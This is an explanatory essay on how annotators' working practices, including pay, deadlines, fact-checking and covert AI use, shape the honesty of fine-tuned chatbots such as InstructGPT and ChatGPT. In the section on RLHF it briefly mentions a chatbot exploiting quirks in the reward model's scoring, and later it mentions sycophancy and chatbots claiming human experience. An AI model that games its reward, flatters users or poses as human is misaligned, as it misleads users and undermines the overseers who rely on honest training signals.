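# How annotation workplace practices shape the honesty of fine-tuned models

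## How do people produce the data that teaches a chatbot to answer?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program that generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time by estimating which token is likely to come next. AI companies build these models in two broad phases. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to make these estimates from an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and picks up grammar, facts and many errors. A pretrained model can continue a document, but it doesn't reliably answer questions. It may follow a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. In the second phase, fine-tuning, the company trains the model further on a much smaller collection of examples and judgements.

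People produce much of this data. Annotators are employees, contractors or crowd workers who are paid to write, rate or correct model answers. Most work through a vendor, a company that recruits and manages them for an AI lab. Their answers and ratings help determine when a chatbot states something flatly, hedges or says it does not know.

### One question through the pipeline

InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of OpenAI's GPT-3 and a forerunner of ChatGPT, set the template for producing this data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built it with about 40 contractors, hired through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the vendor Scale AI. Labs have since added much to the process, including automatic checks on mathematics and code, but the basic steps are easiest to see in this early version.

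Suppose a user asks when the Tay Bridge in Scotland collapsed. An annotator receives the question and writes the answer a good chatbot should give, called a demonstration, such as "The bridge collapsed on 28 December 1879." OpenAI collected demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts, some from users of its commercial service and some that annotators made up. It used them for supervised fine-tuning, which adjusted GPT-3 to make each token of the annotator's answer more probable given the prompt. The procedure doesn't distinguish facts from phrasing, so it treats the date the same way as the word "the". If the annotator had written "I think it was 1879, but I'm not certain", the training would have reinforced the hedge along with the year.

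Next, the fine-tuned model generates several answers to one question, and an annotator ranks them. One answer might give the full date and mention the storm, another might give only the year, a third might blame a ship that struck a pier in 1881, and a fourth might be "I don't know". OpenAI's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time. This saved effort because ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

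From these pairs, across about 33,000 prompts, Ouyang and colleagues trained a reward model. It takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, the score r. For each pair, training reduces this quantity, averaged over all the pairs from the same prompt:

loss = −log σ( r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer) )

The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If two answers have equal scores, the reward model predicts that annotators will split evenly. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that an annotator picks the higher-scoring answer, and a lead of three points to about 95%. The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so the scores depend only on what annotators prefer. If annotators who have never heard of the Tay Bridge like the detail about the ship, the reward model learns to score that sort of answer highly. If they habitually put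 "I don't know" last, it learns to score an admission of ignorance lower than a wrong guess.

The last step is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Starting from the version OpenAI trained on demonstrations, the chatbot answers about 31,000 more prompts, for which annotators have not written or ranked any answers. The reward model scores each answer, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty for straying too far from the starting version limits how much the chatbot can exploit quirks in the scoring. No person needs to read the answers at this stage. The reward model extrapolates from what annotators favored on 33,000 prompts, so their preferences shape how the chatbot answers any question.

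The training had a large effect on behaviour. Annotators preferred the biggest InstructGPT model to a GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and themselves.

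The paper gives little evidence either way about how good that group was at facts. The screening test measured annotators' sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and their skill at spotting harmful text. Pairs of annotators agreed on about 73% of comparisons, the same rate as researchers in an earlier project on summaries, and Ouyang and colleagues considered this high for such varied work. But two people who share a misconception about the Tay Bridge will also agree, so agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

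### From crowd workers to specialists

InstructGPT used 40 contractors, but a single OpenAI project can now include more than ten thousand, according to an internal document cited by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Two of the contractors Cox interviewed worked for Mercor, a vendor that recruits people to review ChatGPT material and forbids them to use AI for the work. Some contractors also check other contractors' submissions.

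Usually, the lab decides what behaviour it wants, a vendor finds and manages the workers, an annotator does the task, and a reviewer accepts the work or sends it back. A researcher at the lab who finds "28 December 1879" in a training file may be three organisational steps away from the person who typed it.

The people who do this work have also changed. Scale AI long relied on Remotasks, a website that offered small tasks to anyone fluent in English, and many of the workers there did not know that Scale owned it. As models improved, their work became less useful for judging them. In May 2024 OpenAI told a gathering of its trainers that it needed "true experts" to supervise and evaluate the models. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists Mercor, Surge, Outlier, DataAnnotation and Micro1 among the middlemen that now supply labs with programmers, lawyers, investment bankers and journalists.

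One example is Project Stagecraft, which the vendor Handshake AI runs for OpenAI. About 3,000 to 4,000 freelancers take part, from fields as varied as livestock farming and civil aviation, according to Digital Today's summary of an April 2026 Business Insider investigation. Each freelancer creates a "job persona" based on their experience in the field and writes a request that a colleague might make, including the background, reference material and expected deliverable. In a passage quoted in Briefly's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*, Business Insider described the project as part of a general move by data-labelling platforms towards tasks that require field expertise or a postgraduate degree.

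Specialists also write rubrics, which are marking schemes for individual tasks. A rubric lists what a good answer must contain, what it must avoid and how many points each item carries. For the Tay Bridge question, it might award most of the points for the right date and deduct some for an invented cause. A person or another model can then grade any number of answers against it, and the lab can use the grades as rewards in training. One specialist's knowledge or mistake can therefore affect the grading of many answers. If the rubric has the wrong year, it will penalise every correct answer the chatbot gives.

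### Project Lily

People still rate chatbot replies. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors reading real ChatGPT conversations and judging the replies. He drew on instruction guides, Slack channels, real prompts, the rating system itself and an interview with someone who handles the prompts, so the outline of the project is well supported even though most of the material is confidential. Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, noted that Anthropic confirmed using human review for users who opt in, and that Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

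A Lily contractor picks a task from a dashboard and works through three stages. The contractor first reads the user's prompt, which can be a whole conversation and sometimes comes with a summary of the user's earlier questions. The contractor then summarises what the user seems to want, and finally rates and critiques a set of replies that ChatGPT generated. For the Tay Bridge question, the summary would take a few seconds, and the contractor would use nearly all their judgement in the third stage. Lily's ratings closely resemble InstructGPT's comparisons, but the written summary and critique also record some of the contractor's thinking.

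One guide that Cox quoted defines an excellent response as one that understands the user's intent, offers "helpful and accurate assistance" and reads as clear, natural and suitably warm. OpenAI also wants the contractors to make ChatGPT less sycophantic (less prone to flatter users and agree with them) and to stop it from presenting itself as human. According to Tech Times' *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), the chatbot may, for example, say that it found some information, but it may not begin a sentence with "as a chef, I like to". This is a kind of honesty rule, because it stops the chatbot from claiming experience it doesn't have.

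The role of accuracy is less clear. The guide names it, but Tech Times reports that Lily contractors flag only obvious mistakes and infers that other teams check the facts. Both accounts could be right if the guide describes the ideal reply and OpenAI divides up the work of judging it. In that case, a contractor rating answers to the bridge question could reasonably prefer a warm, clear reply with the wrong year to a stiff one with the right year, since few readers would find "1878" obviously mistaken and the contractor would have no duty to look it up. One reviewer also complained that the rules keep changing and often contradict each other, which doesn't help make the ratings consistent.

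### Honesty, truthfulness and calibration

Whether the reply with the wrong year is dishonest depends on what information the model has, and people often confuse three separate ideas here.

An answer is truthful if it is true, whether or not the model knows it is. "The Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879" is a truthful answer from any source, even one that guessed the date.

A model is honest if it asserts only what its own knowledge supports and says so when it does not know. If a model is asked the bridge question twenty separate times and answers 1879 four times and various other years the rest, it is guessing. A user who receives one of the four correct replies, stated without any hedge, gets an answer that is true but dishonest. A model whose pretraining text consistently gave the year as 1878 would be honest in repeating that date, even though it is wrong.

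Calibration is the match between how confident a model sounds or is and how often it is right. Suppose a chatbot answers a hundred questions about historical disasters and says each time that it is about 80% sure. If about 80 of the answers are correct, it is well calibrated, and if only 50 are, it is overconfident. Calibration can only be judged over many answers. A model can also be underconfident. Ouyang and colleagues reported that InstructGPT still made up facts and sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

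Their paper introduces honesty as a goal, meaning that a model should not fabricate information or mislead the user, but then evaluates whether models are "truthful". The switch is understandable, because anyone can check an answer against a reference book, whereas checking honesty requires evidence about what the model knew. But a lab that measures only truthfulness will count a lucky guess as a success.

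Annotators matter here because of the knowledge gap, the difference between what the annotator knew or looked up and what the model has learned. An annotator with an encyclopedia open might add to the demonstration that Thomas Bouch designed the bridge. That name may have appeared often in the model's pretraining data, or hardly at all, and the annotator generally can't tell which. The gap can also run the other way, since a current model has learned far more about most subjects than most individual raters know. This is one reason labs now look for specialists.

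### Answers from a text and answers from knowledge

The size of the gap depends heavily on the type of question. A user might paste in a newspaper report of the disaster and ask what date it gives. The annotator, the model and anyone who later checks the answer all have the same page in front of them, so there is almost no gap to speak of. Ouyang and colleagues call such tasks "closed-domain". (The similar term "closed-book", common elsewhere in the field, means nearly the opposite: the model gets no text and must answer from what it learned in training.)

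On closed-domain tasks, InstructGPT made things up about half as often as GPT-3, in 21% of cases against 41%. Here, a hallucination is any information in the reply that is missing from the supplied text, so even correctly naming Bouch would be one if the newspaper report had left him out. This definition is narrower than the usual one, a false statement presented as fact, though people often take the figures as a measure of hallucination in general.

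When the user supplies no text, the model can draw only on what it learned in pretraining and fine-tuning, while the annotator can use memory and usually a web browser. Ouyang and colleagues tested this case with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of common misconceptions, and there too InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers more often than GPT-3. Neither this result nor the one for supplied text implies the other. A model can, for example, learn to stick to a text it is given and still invent facts when it has none. Chatbots that search the web can find a text to work from for some of these questions, but only when they actually run a search.

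An annotator's working habits therefore matter most for questions without a text. The training data records very little about those habits, so they have to be studied directly. A demonstration typically reaches the model as a prompt and an answer. Three annotators might all write that the Tay Bridge fell on 28 December 1879, one from memory, one after checking two reference works and one by copying the first search result. Supervised fine-tuning treats the three sentences the same way. A comparison normally records which answer the annotator preferred, but not whether they checked the date before choosing.

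## Do annotators write from memory, look things up, copy, or ask another AI?

Annotators can write from memory, consult reference works or search results, and now ask another chatbot. People doing similar work have done all of these things, but no lab has published figures for its own projects, so the evidence has to come from elsewhere. A few organisations have released the rules they gave to the people writing answers, and one vendor's rules leaked. Academic researchers have recorded what people type and paste on crowdwork platforms, and some contractors who work on ChatGPT have talked to a reporter.

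### What the rules allow

Databricks, a software company, had thousands of its own employees write the 15,000 or so prompts and responses in Dolly, a dataset it released in 2023 for anyone to use. It barred them from using generative AI to write either one. It also told them to avoid every source on the web except Wikipedia, which it allowed only for certain kinds of task. On the other tasks, an employee who followed the rules had little to go on but memory.

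Databricks had a commercial reason to ban employees from using AI to write its training data. According to Tech Brew's *Why Databricks tapped its entire workforce to write training data* (2023), many earlier open-source rivals to ChatGPT, including the first version of Dolly, were trained on ChatGPT's output. OpenAI's terms forbid using that output to train a competing model, so those rivals couldn't be used commercially. Databricks had its employees write new data to avoid this problem, and anyone who pasted in a ChatGPT answer would have brought it back.

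Halfway through collecting the dataset, Databricks let employees answer questions that colleagues had written, and asked them to pick only those they could reasonably be expected to answer correctly. This is a sensible precaution when people write from memory, but it probably also means that the dataset contains few examples of a person admitting ignorance, because anyone who didn't know an answer could choose another question.

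How closely the employees followed these rules is uncertain. Databricks kept the instructions short so that more people would finish the tasks, acknowledged that this might have made the data less rigorous, and added a "caveat emptor" for its users. Its chief executive, Ali Ghodsi, told Tech Brew that management had set up incentives for employees to submit examples and improve one another's in a "gamified" way. Such incentives give people a reason to produce a lot of text quickly, which is easier to do by copying.

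The dataset's history contains traces of copying. Databricks once corrected records in which the response was identical to the reference text, a passage that employees copied from Wikipedia for some tasks so that a question could be asked about it. Most likely, somebody had pasted the same passage into both boxes. The company deleted the reference text from these records and relabelled them as open questions, which come without a text. The copied passages thus became examples of how to answer from general knowledge. The log entry doesn't include the number of records affected, which may have been only a handful.

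In another clean-up, Databricks removed the bracketed citation marks that come with text copied from Wikipedia. There was good reason to delete them, since they made the text worse for training, but they were also one of the few signs in the data of where a sentence had come from. They didn't prove that anyone had broken a rule, because employees were supposed to copy reference passages.

LAION's *Guidelines* for OpenAssistant took nearly the opposite approach to research. LAION is a non-profit that publishes open datasets, and OpenAssistant was its attempt to build an open rival to ChatGPT from conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. The volunteers were unpaid, so they are not annotators in the sense used here, but they did the same work. Volunteers writing the chatbot's replies were to present only information that credible sources had verified, and to warn the user about anything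 unverified. For the bridge question, a volunteer would have to look up the date even if fairly sure of it.

The guidelines also forbade volunteers to paste text from other sources, including ChatGPT, "without editing", which suggests that an edited ChatGPT answer was acceptable. LAION's instructions for raters, *Classifying an assistant reply*, are stricter. They prohibit replies generated by other chatbots, and raters should penalise them. A volunteer who asked ChatGPT about the Tay Bridge and reworded the reply would have followed the writing guidelines but broken the rule in the rating instructions.

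Under one guideline, volunteers were not to supply information that the chatbot couldn't have, such as the current weather. This is a good rule, but it catches only the obvious cases, not facts like the name of a bridge's designer.

LAION also asked raters to research whether a reply was accurate, and to skip it if they couldn't find out. It told them to rank a reply that admitted not knowing the answer below correct replies and above incorrect ones, so "I don't know" would rank above the story about a ship striking a pier in 1881. A lab would want a reward model to learn this ordering, but the method works only if the raters do the research.

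The rules for commercial projects are mostly secret, but in July 2025 Business Insider found a spreadsheet in an open Google Drive folder belonging to the vendor Surge AI. According to Tom's Guide's *Claude AI training leak reveals trusted and banned websites*, the spreadsheet listed more than 120 websites that workers could use when they wrote prompts and answers for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, and more than 50 that they had to avoid. The permitted sites included Harvard, Bloomberg, the Mayo Clinic and the US National Institutes of Health. The barred sites included the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal, Reddit, the academic publisher Wiley and Stanford University.

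Tom's Guide considered licensing or copyright the most likely reason for the difference between these lists, and pointed out that Reddit had recently sued Anthropic over its use of data. Reliability can't explain the difference, since it would be odd to trust Harvard's website and distrust Stanford's. So even a detailed list of sources may have little to do with whether the answers are true. Anthropic told Business Insider that it had no knowledge of the list, which Surge had reportedly drawn up on its own. If that's right, Surge was deciding which sources Claude's training answers could rely on without Anthropic's knowledge.

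The list shows that looking things up was a normal part of the job on this project, but not how often workers opened the permitted sites or whether they avoided the others.

### Summaries on Mechanical Turk

For *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023) hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. To see how they actually worked, the researchers recorded their keystrokes, including everything they copied or pasted.

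The task came from a 2019 experiment on how information gets lost as people pass it along. Each worker condensed a *New England Journal of Medicine* abstract, on a topic such as vaccination or breast cancer, to about 100 words. The task paid one dollar for an estimated four minutes of work, or 15 dollars an hour. Around 1 June 2023, six months after ChatGPT launched, 44 workers submitted 48 summaries. The researchers removed two duplicates, leaving 46.

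The researchers then had to work out which of these a chatbot had written. Off-the-shelf detectors weren't good enough. GPTZero, a popular one, recognised only six of ten summaries they had made with ChatGPT, so they trained a classifier for this task. Their examples of human writing were the 16 original abstracts and 128 summaries from the 2019 experiment, which took place before ChatGPT existed. For examples of AI writing, they gave ChatGPT the workers' instructions and generated 320 summaries. The classifier was right 99% of the time on summaries it hadn't seen, and 97% of the time when the abstracts were also new to it.

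The classifier outputs a probability that a text is AI-written, so the count depends on the cutoff. With a cutoff of 50%, 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) were counted as AI-written, and with a cutoff of 98%, 15 (33%) were. This is the source of the often-quoted estimate that 33–46% of crowd workers used AI. The range reflects the two cutoffs, though people sometimes read it as a margin of error. The actual margin is wider because the sample is so small, with a 95% confidence interval of 20% to 45% for the lower figure and 31% to 61% for the higher one.

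The keystrokes provided a separate check on the classifier. Five workers' summaries contained no pasted text, and the classifier judged all five to be human. The 15 summaries it was most confident about all involved pasting. Veselovsky and colleagues also measured the longest stretch of text that each summary shared with the abstract. If a summary contained pasted text but shared little with the abstract, the pasted words probably came from somewhere else. The classifier attributed ten of the 13 summaries with an overlap below 10% to AI. Workers had also often copied the task instructions, as a person would before giving them to a chatbot.

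The logs also contain a lot of ordinary copying. Workers pasted text in 41 of the 46 summaries, and at its stricter setting the classifier labeled 26 of those as human-written. Some of these workers may have drafted their summaries in another program, but many had copied complicated phrases or long passages from the abstract. An annotator writing about the Tay Bridge can likewise copy from the first search result, and a ban on chatbots wouldn't prevent it.

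I would not want to carry the exact percentages over to other work.

The researchers chose summarising because it is laborious for a person and easy for a chatbot, so the rate of AI use may be unusually high. They had no independent way of knowing who had used AI, and five typed summaries are a small sample for checking how often the classifier wrongly flagged human writing. The classifier was also trained to detect ChatGPT's text, so it might have missed text from other chatbots. Because the abstract supplied all the facts, the experiment is weak evidence of what people do when they have to find the facts themselves.

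In one respect, though, annotators may be even more tempted to use AI when writing demonstrations. Veselovsky and colleagues warned that AI use was likely wherever a worker could give the instructions to a chatbot as a prompt. An annotator who writes demonstrations starts with a prompt written for a chatbot and only has to paste it.

### Asking people and watching them

Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, asked online research participants about their AI use, and 34% reported having used it to help them answer open-ended survey questions. According to Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, the study surveyed about 800 people from Prolific, a platform that recruits participants for academic studies, and the researchers promised that admitting to AI use wouldn't affect anyone's eligibility for later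 studies. About a quarter said they used AI sometimes, and fewer than a tenth said they used it very frequently.

The most common reason people gave for using AI was that they needed help expressing their thoughts. Many also used it when they found the instructions unclear. People who never used it often gave moral reasons and described it as a kind of cheating.

The kind of help people get matters a great deal for a model's honesty. An annotator who knows when the Tay Bridge fell and asks a chatbot to tidy up the sentence is still the source of the date, while one who asks the chatbot for the date only decides whether to submit it. The 34% figure includes both kinds of user and concerns opinions more than facts, so we can't use it to estimate how many people let a chatbot supply the content.

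In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) surveyed 250 people in the United States, recruited from Prolific and Mechanical Turk, about drones and privacy. The short survey ran in July and August 2025 and logged everything participants copied and pasted. Xu and Malkin suspected a participant of using AI if the person copied text from the survey and pasted in at least ten words from outside it, or pasted something for every open-ended question. They also counted anyone who admitted using AI at the end.

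On the basic five-minute version, 4 of the 50 participants from Prolific (8%) were flagged, compared with 41 of the 49 from Mechanical Turk (83.7%). Both groups took the same survey for the same pay, and both needed an approval rate above 98%. The choice of platform made far more difference than anything else that was tried.

The 84% figure for Mechanical Turk is a poor guess for a lab's project. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, which may mean that they were working together or that a few people were running several accounts. None of the Prolific participants did. A vendor that knows who its workers are should have less of this problem. The figure is more useful for showing how little a lab can learn from an approval rating, since all of these accounts had excellent ones.

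The 8% on Prolific is compatible with the 34% that Zhang and colleagues obtained from the same platform, because the 8% is the share of people who appeared to use AI on a particular five-minute survey, while the 34% is the share who said they had ever used it on surveys. Someone who asks a chatbot for help once a month would usually count toward the 34% but not the 8%.

Xu and Malkin compared what participants said about their AI use with logs of their pasting, which helps show how far to trust self-reports. They told participants that their answer about AI wouldn't affect their pay. All 150 people from Prolific denied using it, including the few whose pasting suggested otherwise. On Mechanical Turk, 19 people admitted it, 17 of whom had already aroused suspicion by pasting. The published percentages imply that 39 people there aroused suspicion through pasting alone, so more than half of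 them did not admit using AI. Some of the admissions may also be unreliable, because a person who clicks at random will sometimes click "yes". Surveys like the one by Zhang and colleagues probably underestimate AI use. An annotator whose contract forbids AI has much more to lose by admitting it than a survey participant does.

The suspected AI users weren't careful in the rest of the survey either. Only 67% of them passed a simple multiple-choice check on whether they had understood a paragraph, compared with 91% of the others. Xu and Malkin found that current chatbots answered this question correctly, so they guess that these participants used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest without paying attention. If annotators behave similarly, a chatbot's answer to the bridge question would often reach the lab without anyone checking the date.

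Looking things up is harder to measure than pasting, because a person who reads the answer in another tab and types it in leaves almost no trace. A survey page can detect that someone switched tabs, but not what they did there. Survey researchers have long worried about lookups, because participants who search for the answers to knowledge questions seem better informed than they are.

Xu and Malkin tested whether frequent tab switching could identify the suspected AI users. It classified about 80% of participants correctly, only slightly better than the 77% that flagging nobody would have achieved, since just 46 of the 199 people in this analysis were suspects. People also leave a survey to look up a word, read a message or do something else, and the log doesn't show why they left. A vendor that records only tab switches would therefore struggle to tell a conscientious annotator who checks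 two reference works from one who consults a chatbot.

### What the people collecting the data notice

Most people who commission written answers don't log keystrokes, so they rely on what they notice. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred of them had collected free-text answers from crowd workers, and 44 of those had seen responses they believed AI had written. Training machine-learning models was a goal for 38 of the hundred, so this group is closer to AI labs than typical survey researchers are.

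The 44 researchers had each noticed AI use at least once, but the share of answers that came from AI could be anywhere from 1% to most of them. The other 56 may have designed their studies well, been fooled, or never looked. Velutharambath and colleagues lean towards thinking that many cases went unnoticed, because the most experienced researchers were the most likely to report AI use. Of those with over five years in crowdsourcing, 60% had observed it. But experienced researchers may simply have run more studies and so had more chances to encounter AI use, without being better at spotting it.

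Their main clues were writing that resembled AI's and unusually fast work, each of which 28 of the 44 mentioned. Nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI, and only five used detection software.

Speed may be a less reliable sign of AI use than it seems. In the drone survey, suspected AI users took a median of about ten minutes, against about six for everyone else. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so it doesn't show that AI slows people down, but there was no sign that AI users were faster, as Xu and Malkin had expected. Copying a question, waiting for a reply and pasting it back can take longer than typing a short sentence. Researchers who look for fast workers will catch those who don't read anything, but may miss those who use ChatGPT.

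Judging answers by their style worked better in the same study, at least for now. Two people read the answers without using the paste logs and mostly suspected the participants whom the logs had flagged, though they missed 11 of those and suspected six others. When the survey asked for the shape of a red ball, most people wrote "round" or "circle", while most of the suspected AI users wrote "sphere" or "spherical", and 41% of them used more than one word. Sixteen of the 46 suspected users said they would like to have dinner with a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other participants. These people made no effort to hide their AI use, and a worker who asked the AI for a short, casual answer would be much harder to spot.

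What researchers do with the suspicious answers varies. Among the 44, a little over half excluded them, and about a quarter kept them with a label. Six left them in the data with no special treatment, according to Velutharambath and colleagues. Anyone who later trained a model on those six datasets would have no way of telling which answers came from a person. (Nine of the 155 researchers also admitted to using AI to fill in parts of this very survey, which hadn't asked them not to.)

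### Contractors on OpenAI's projects

Most evidence from inside the industry comes from Cox, who reported in September 2026 that multiple contractors had lost their jobs on OpenAI projects for using AI. He spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents. One contractor said that colleagues used AI "all the time" and that it was the surest way to get dismissed. This person said that in a group of thousands, "there are tons that have been caught". Two of the three knew of dismissals, and all three said that those who review other contractors' work are also forbidden to use AI.

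Another contractor admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter, in which the employer cited problems with the "authenticity" of the work. The contractor explained, "I just needed a little boost". That sounds much like the reason given by the Prolific participants who wanted help expressing themselves, though Cox doesn't report whether the AI supplied the wording or the substance.

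Mercor, whose ban on AI covered two of Cox's sources, told him that it invests heavily in tools to detect misuse and immediately removes any expert from a project once it confirms a case. It did not say how many experts it had removed.

The written instructions for reviewers forbid GPTZero and all other detection tools, which they call unreliable. Reviewers can't even use Grammarly or AI translation when writing feedback. They look for repetitive words, punctuation typical of AI, such as too many dashes, and work that arrives very quickly. The instructions ask them to judge the overall pattern rather than rely on a single clue. Reviewers may not tell a contractor what made them suspicious, because this would make AI use easier to hide. In Slack channels, reviewers and other contractors post examples and ask whether they are AI-generated. "Usually the answer is yes," one of them told Cox.

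LAION had allowed its volunteers to use detectors, with a warning that they make mistakes in both directions. OpenAI's projects rely on human judgement instead, which is the better rule given that GPTZero missed four of the ten ChatGPT summaries in the Mechanical Turk study. Detectors also flag human writing, which does real damage when a false accusation can get someone fired. But human judgement has the weaknesses already described. Reviewers will find the careless users of AI, but they will sometimes suspect the wrong people because of their speed. Nobody confirms the answers in those Slack channels, so "usually yes" may partly reflect that people post only examples that already look suspicious.

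The actual rate of AI use on lab projects is unknown, and any figure for the share of AI-written answers in a commercial chatbot's training data, whether a third or another number, is a guess. Dismissals prove that some contractors use AI, but counting them would understate the rate because it would miss everyone who avoided detection. The academic percentages can't be assumed to apply to lab projects, because the work and the risks differ. A Mechanical Turk worker who summarises an abstract for a dollar risks a rejected submission, while a Mercor contractor risks a job and may have been hired for knowing the subject well, which should make AI use less common. But contractors also handle prompts all day that a chatbot could answer in seconds, and some find the work tedious, which should make it more common.

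Even less is known about how often annotators write from memory, look things up or copy. The Surge list shows that one vendor expected its workers to consult websites, and the Dolly records suggest that some employees pasted text they were supposed to write themselves.

Annotators can also rate replies without relying on any source. A fourth contractor, who has worked on models for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes ignored the replies and chose one at random, or deliberately picked the worst. They doubted that this made much difference, since hundreds of other people were also rating. A single rater who chooses at random does mostly add noise.

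## How do pay, deadlines and hiring affect whether annotators check facts?

Pay and deadlines affect every rater on a project at once, whereas one rater who picks bad answers on purpose hardly matters among hundreds. If looking things up costs raters money, many of them will skip the same checks and tend to approve whatever looks right at a glance, so their mistakes won't cancel out.

### What an annotator earns by skipping the check

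Suppose a vendor pays $6 for each finished answer. An annotator who looks up the Tay Bridge collapse in two sources and corrects the reply needs 20 minutes per answer, which works out to $18 an hour. An annotator who glances at the reply and trusts their memory needs five minutes and earns $72 an hour.

The vendor can refuse to pay for bad work, which reduces the $72. Skipping the check still pays as long as

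$72 × (1 − share of unchecked work refused) > $18

Annotators earn more by skipping fact checks until the vendor rejects more than 75% of unchecked answers, assuming it accepts all the checked ones. Few vendors could reject that many, because many unchecked answers are correct anyway. If an annotator's memory is right 70% of the time, a reviewer who catches every mistake will reject only 30% of the answers, and the annotator will still make about $50 an hour.

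Raising the pay per answer doesn't help if annotators always have another task waiting. At $12 per answer, both hourly figures double and the threshold stays at 75%, because it depends only on the ratio of five minutes to twenty. A vendor could do more by making checking faster, for example by supplying good sources with the question.

Annotators paid by the hour lose nothing by checking facts if they are paid for all the time they spend, but vendors often limit the paid time per answer. If the limit is five minutes, an annotator on $15 an hour can do a quick search without losing pay, but one who spends 20 minutes on a careful check earns $1.25 for it, or $3.75 an hour.

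Other vendors pay only for work they accept. Mindrift, for instance, pays freelancers per accurately completed task, according to the Pulitzer Center. How much this encourages accuracy depends on the reviewer. If the reviewer is also in a hurry, the annotator's best strategy is to write something that looks right, because the reviewer won't look it up.

A bonus for accuracy is a good incentive, but someone has to know the correct answers to award it. Vendors can address this by mixing a few questions with known answers into the ordinary work. Annotators who can't tell which questions these are have a reason to be careful with all of them.

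### The risk of dismissal

If the vendor dismisses annotators it catches skipping checks, they lose their future earnings as well as the $6. For an annotator with 200 hours left on the project and no other job lined up, careful work at $18 an hour is worth $3,600. Skipping checks for an hour brings in an extra $54, so they can expect to lose money if it carries more than a 1.5% chance of dismissal. At twelve answers an hour, the vendor would need to catch and dismiss someone for only about one unchecked answer in 800, which is far easier than refusing three quarters of them.

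The threat of dismissal is much weaker on short projects. An annotator with ten hours of work left has only $180 to lose, so the chance of dismissal would have to exceed 30% an hour to deter them from skipping fact checks.

Whether annotators check facts also depends on what they lose their jobs for. The threat of dismissal has no effect on checking if a vendor dismisses careful and careless annotators at the same rate. But if the vendor dismisses slow annotators, checking a fact is riskier for them than skipping the check. Many of the people who rate answers for Google describe roughly this situation.

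### Three minutes per answer

The Bloomberg investigation *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors* (Alba, 2023) drew on interviews with contract workers and on the instructions they had to follow. The workers rated answers from Bard, which Google later renamed Gemini, on subjects such as medication doses and state laws, without any special expertise. They worked for vendors including Appen and Accenture, some for as little as $14 an hour, and some tasks had a three-minute deadline.

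In its guidelines, Google asked raters to make sure that answers contained nothing inaccurate or misleading. But it told them to rely on their "current knowledge or quick web search", so a rater could follow the rules without checking anything. When raters assessed helpfulness, Google also told them, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check."

One example in the guidelines was an answer to the question "Who is Michael Jackson?" that gave the year of the film *Moonwalker* as 1983 instead of 1988. Under the guidelines, this error counted as minor in context. That's fair for one answer, since few people asking that question need the film's year. But if thousands of raters apply the same rule, a model is penalized very little for adding precise details that are wrong.

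Google replied that some of these workers may have been rating tone or presentation rather than accuracy, that the ratings don't directly affect what its models say, and that it has other ways to improve accuracy. Splitting up the work like this is reasonable, and OpenAI may do the same on Project Lily. But Google's reply doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the guidelines told raters to judge accuracy too and the deadlines gave them little time to do it.

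Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater, warned Congress in a letter that the speed of the work could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". He told Alba that an automated system flagged raters who took too long. Google disputed this and said its suppliers set pay and hours, and that Appen handled performance reviews. Appen didn't respond.

Time pressure was still a common complaint two years later. In September 2025, AWU-CWA, a union of Google workers, and the advocacy group TechEquity published *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, based on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and interviews with 15 of them. Survey respondents earned a median wage of $15 an hour. Employers set an average estimated time per task for 69% of respondents, and more than half of this group felt that the time was often too short to do the task accurately.

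Several workers described what happens when a task takes longer than the time allowed. One, who checks whether YouTube videos break the rules for the vendor Telus, said that if a five-minute task takes ten minutes, Telus pays for only five, though the worker was partly guessing at how the system calculates pay. A former worker for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, said that on some projects a task expires after an hour and pays nothing. At another vendor, a worker recalled that the man in charge of rating projects for Google told a meeting, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job".

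More than 60% of the respondents at least occasionally skip a task or pass it to someone else because they have too little time, and 33% do so frequently every week. This is good for the data, since a skipped question does less harm than a guess. But according to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google used to encourage raters to skip material they lacked the expertise to judge, and in late 2024 began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood instead. A rater who doesn't understand pharmacology will then rate an answer about drug interactions mostly on its prose.

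In the report's detailed results, 46% of workers said that several times a week or more they get tasks they aren't adequately trained for, and another 37% said this happens at least once a month. The report's headline figure is that 87% "regularly" get such tasks, which seems to count everyone except the 13% who answered "never". The 46% fits the word "regularly" better and is still high.

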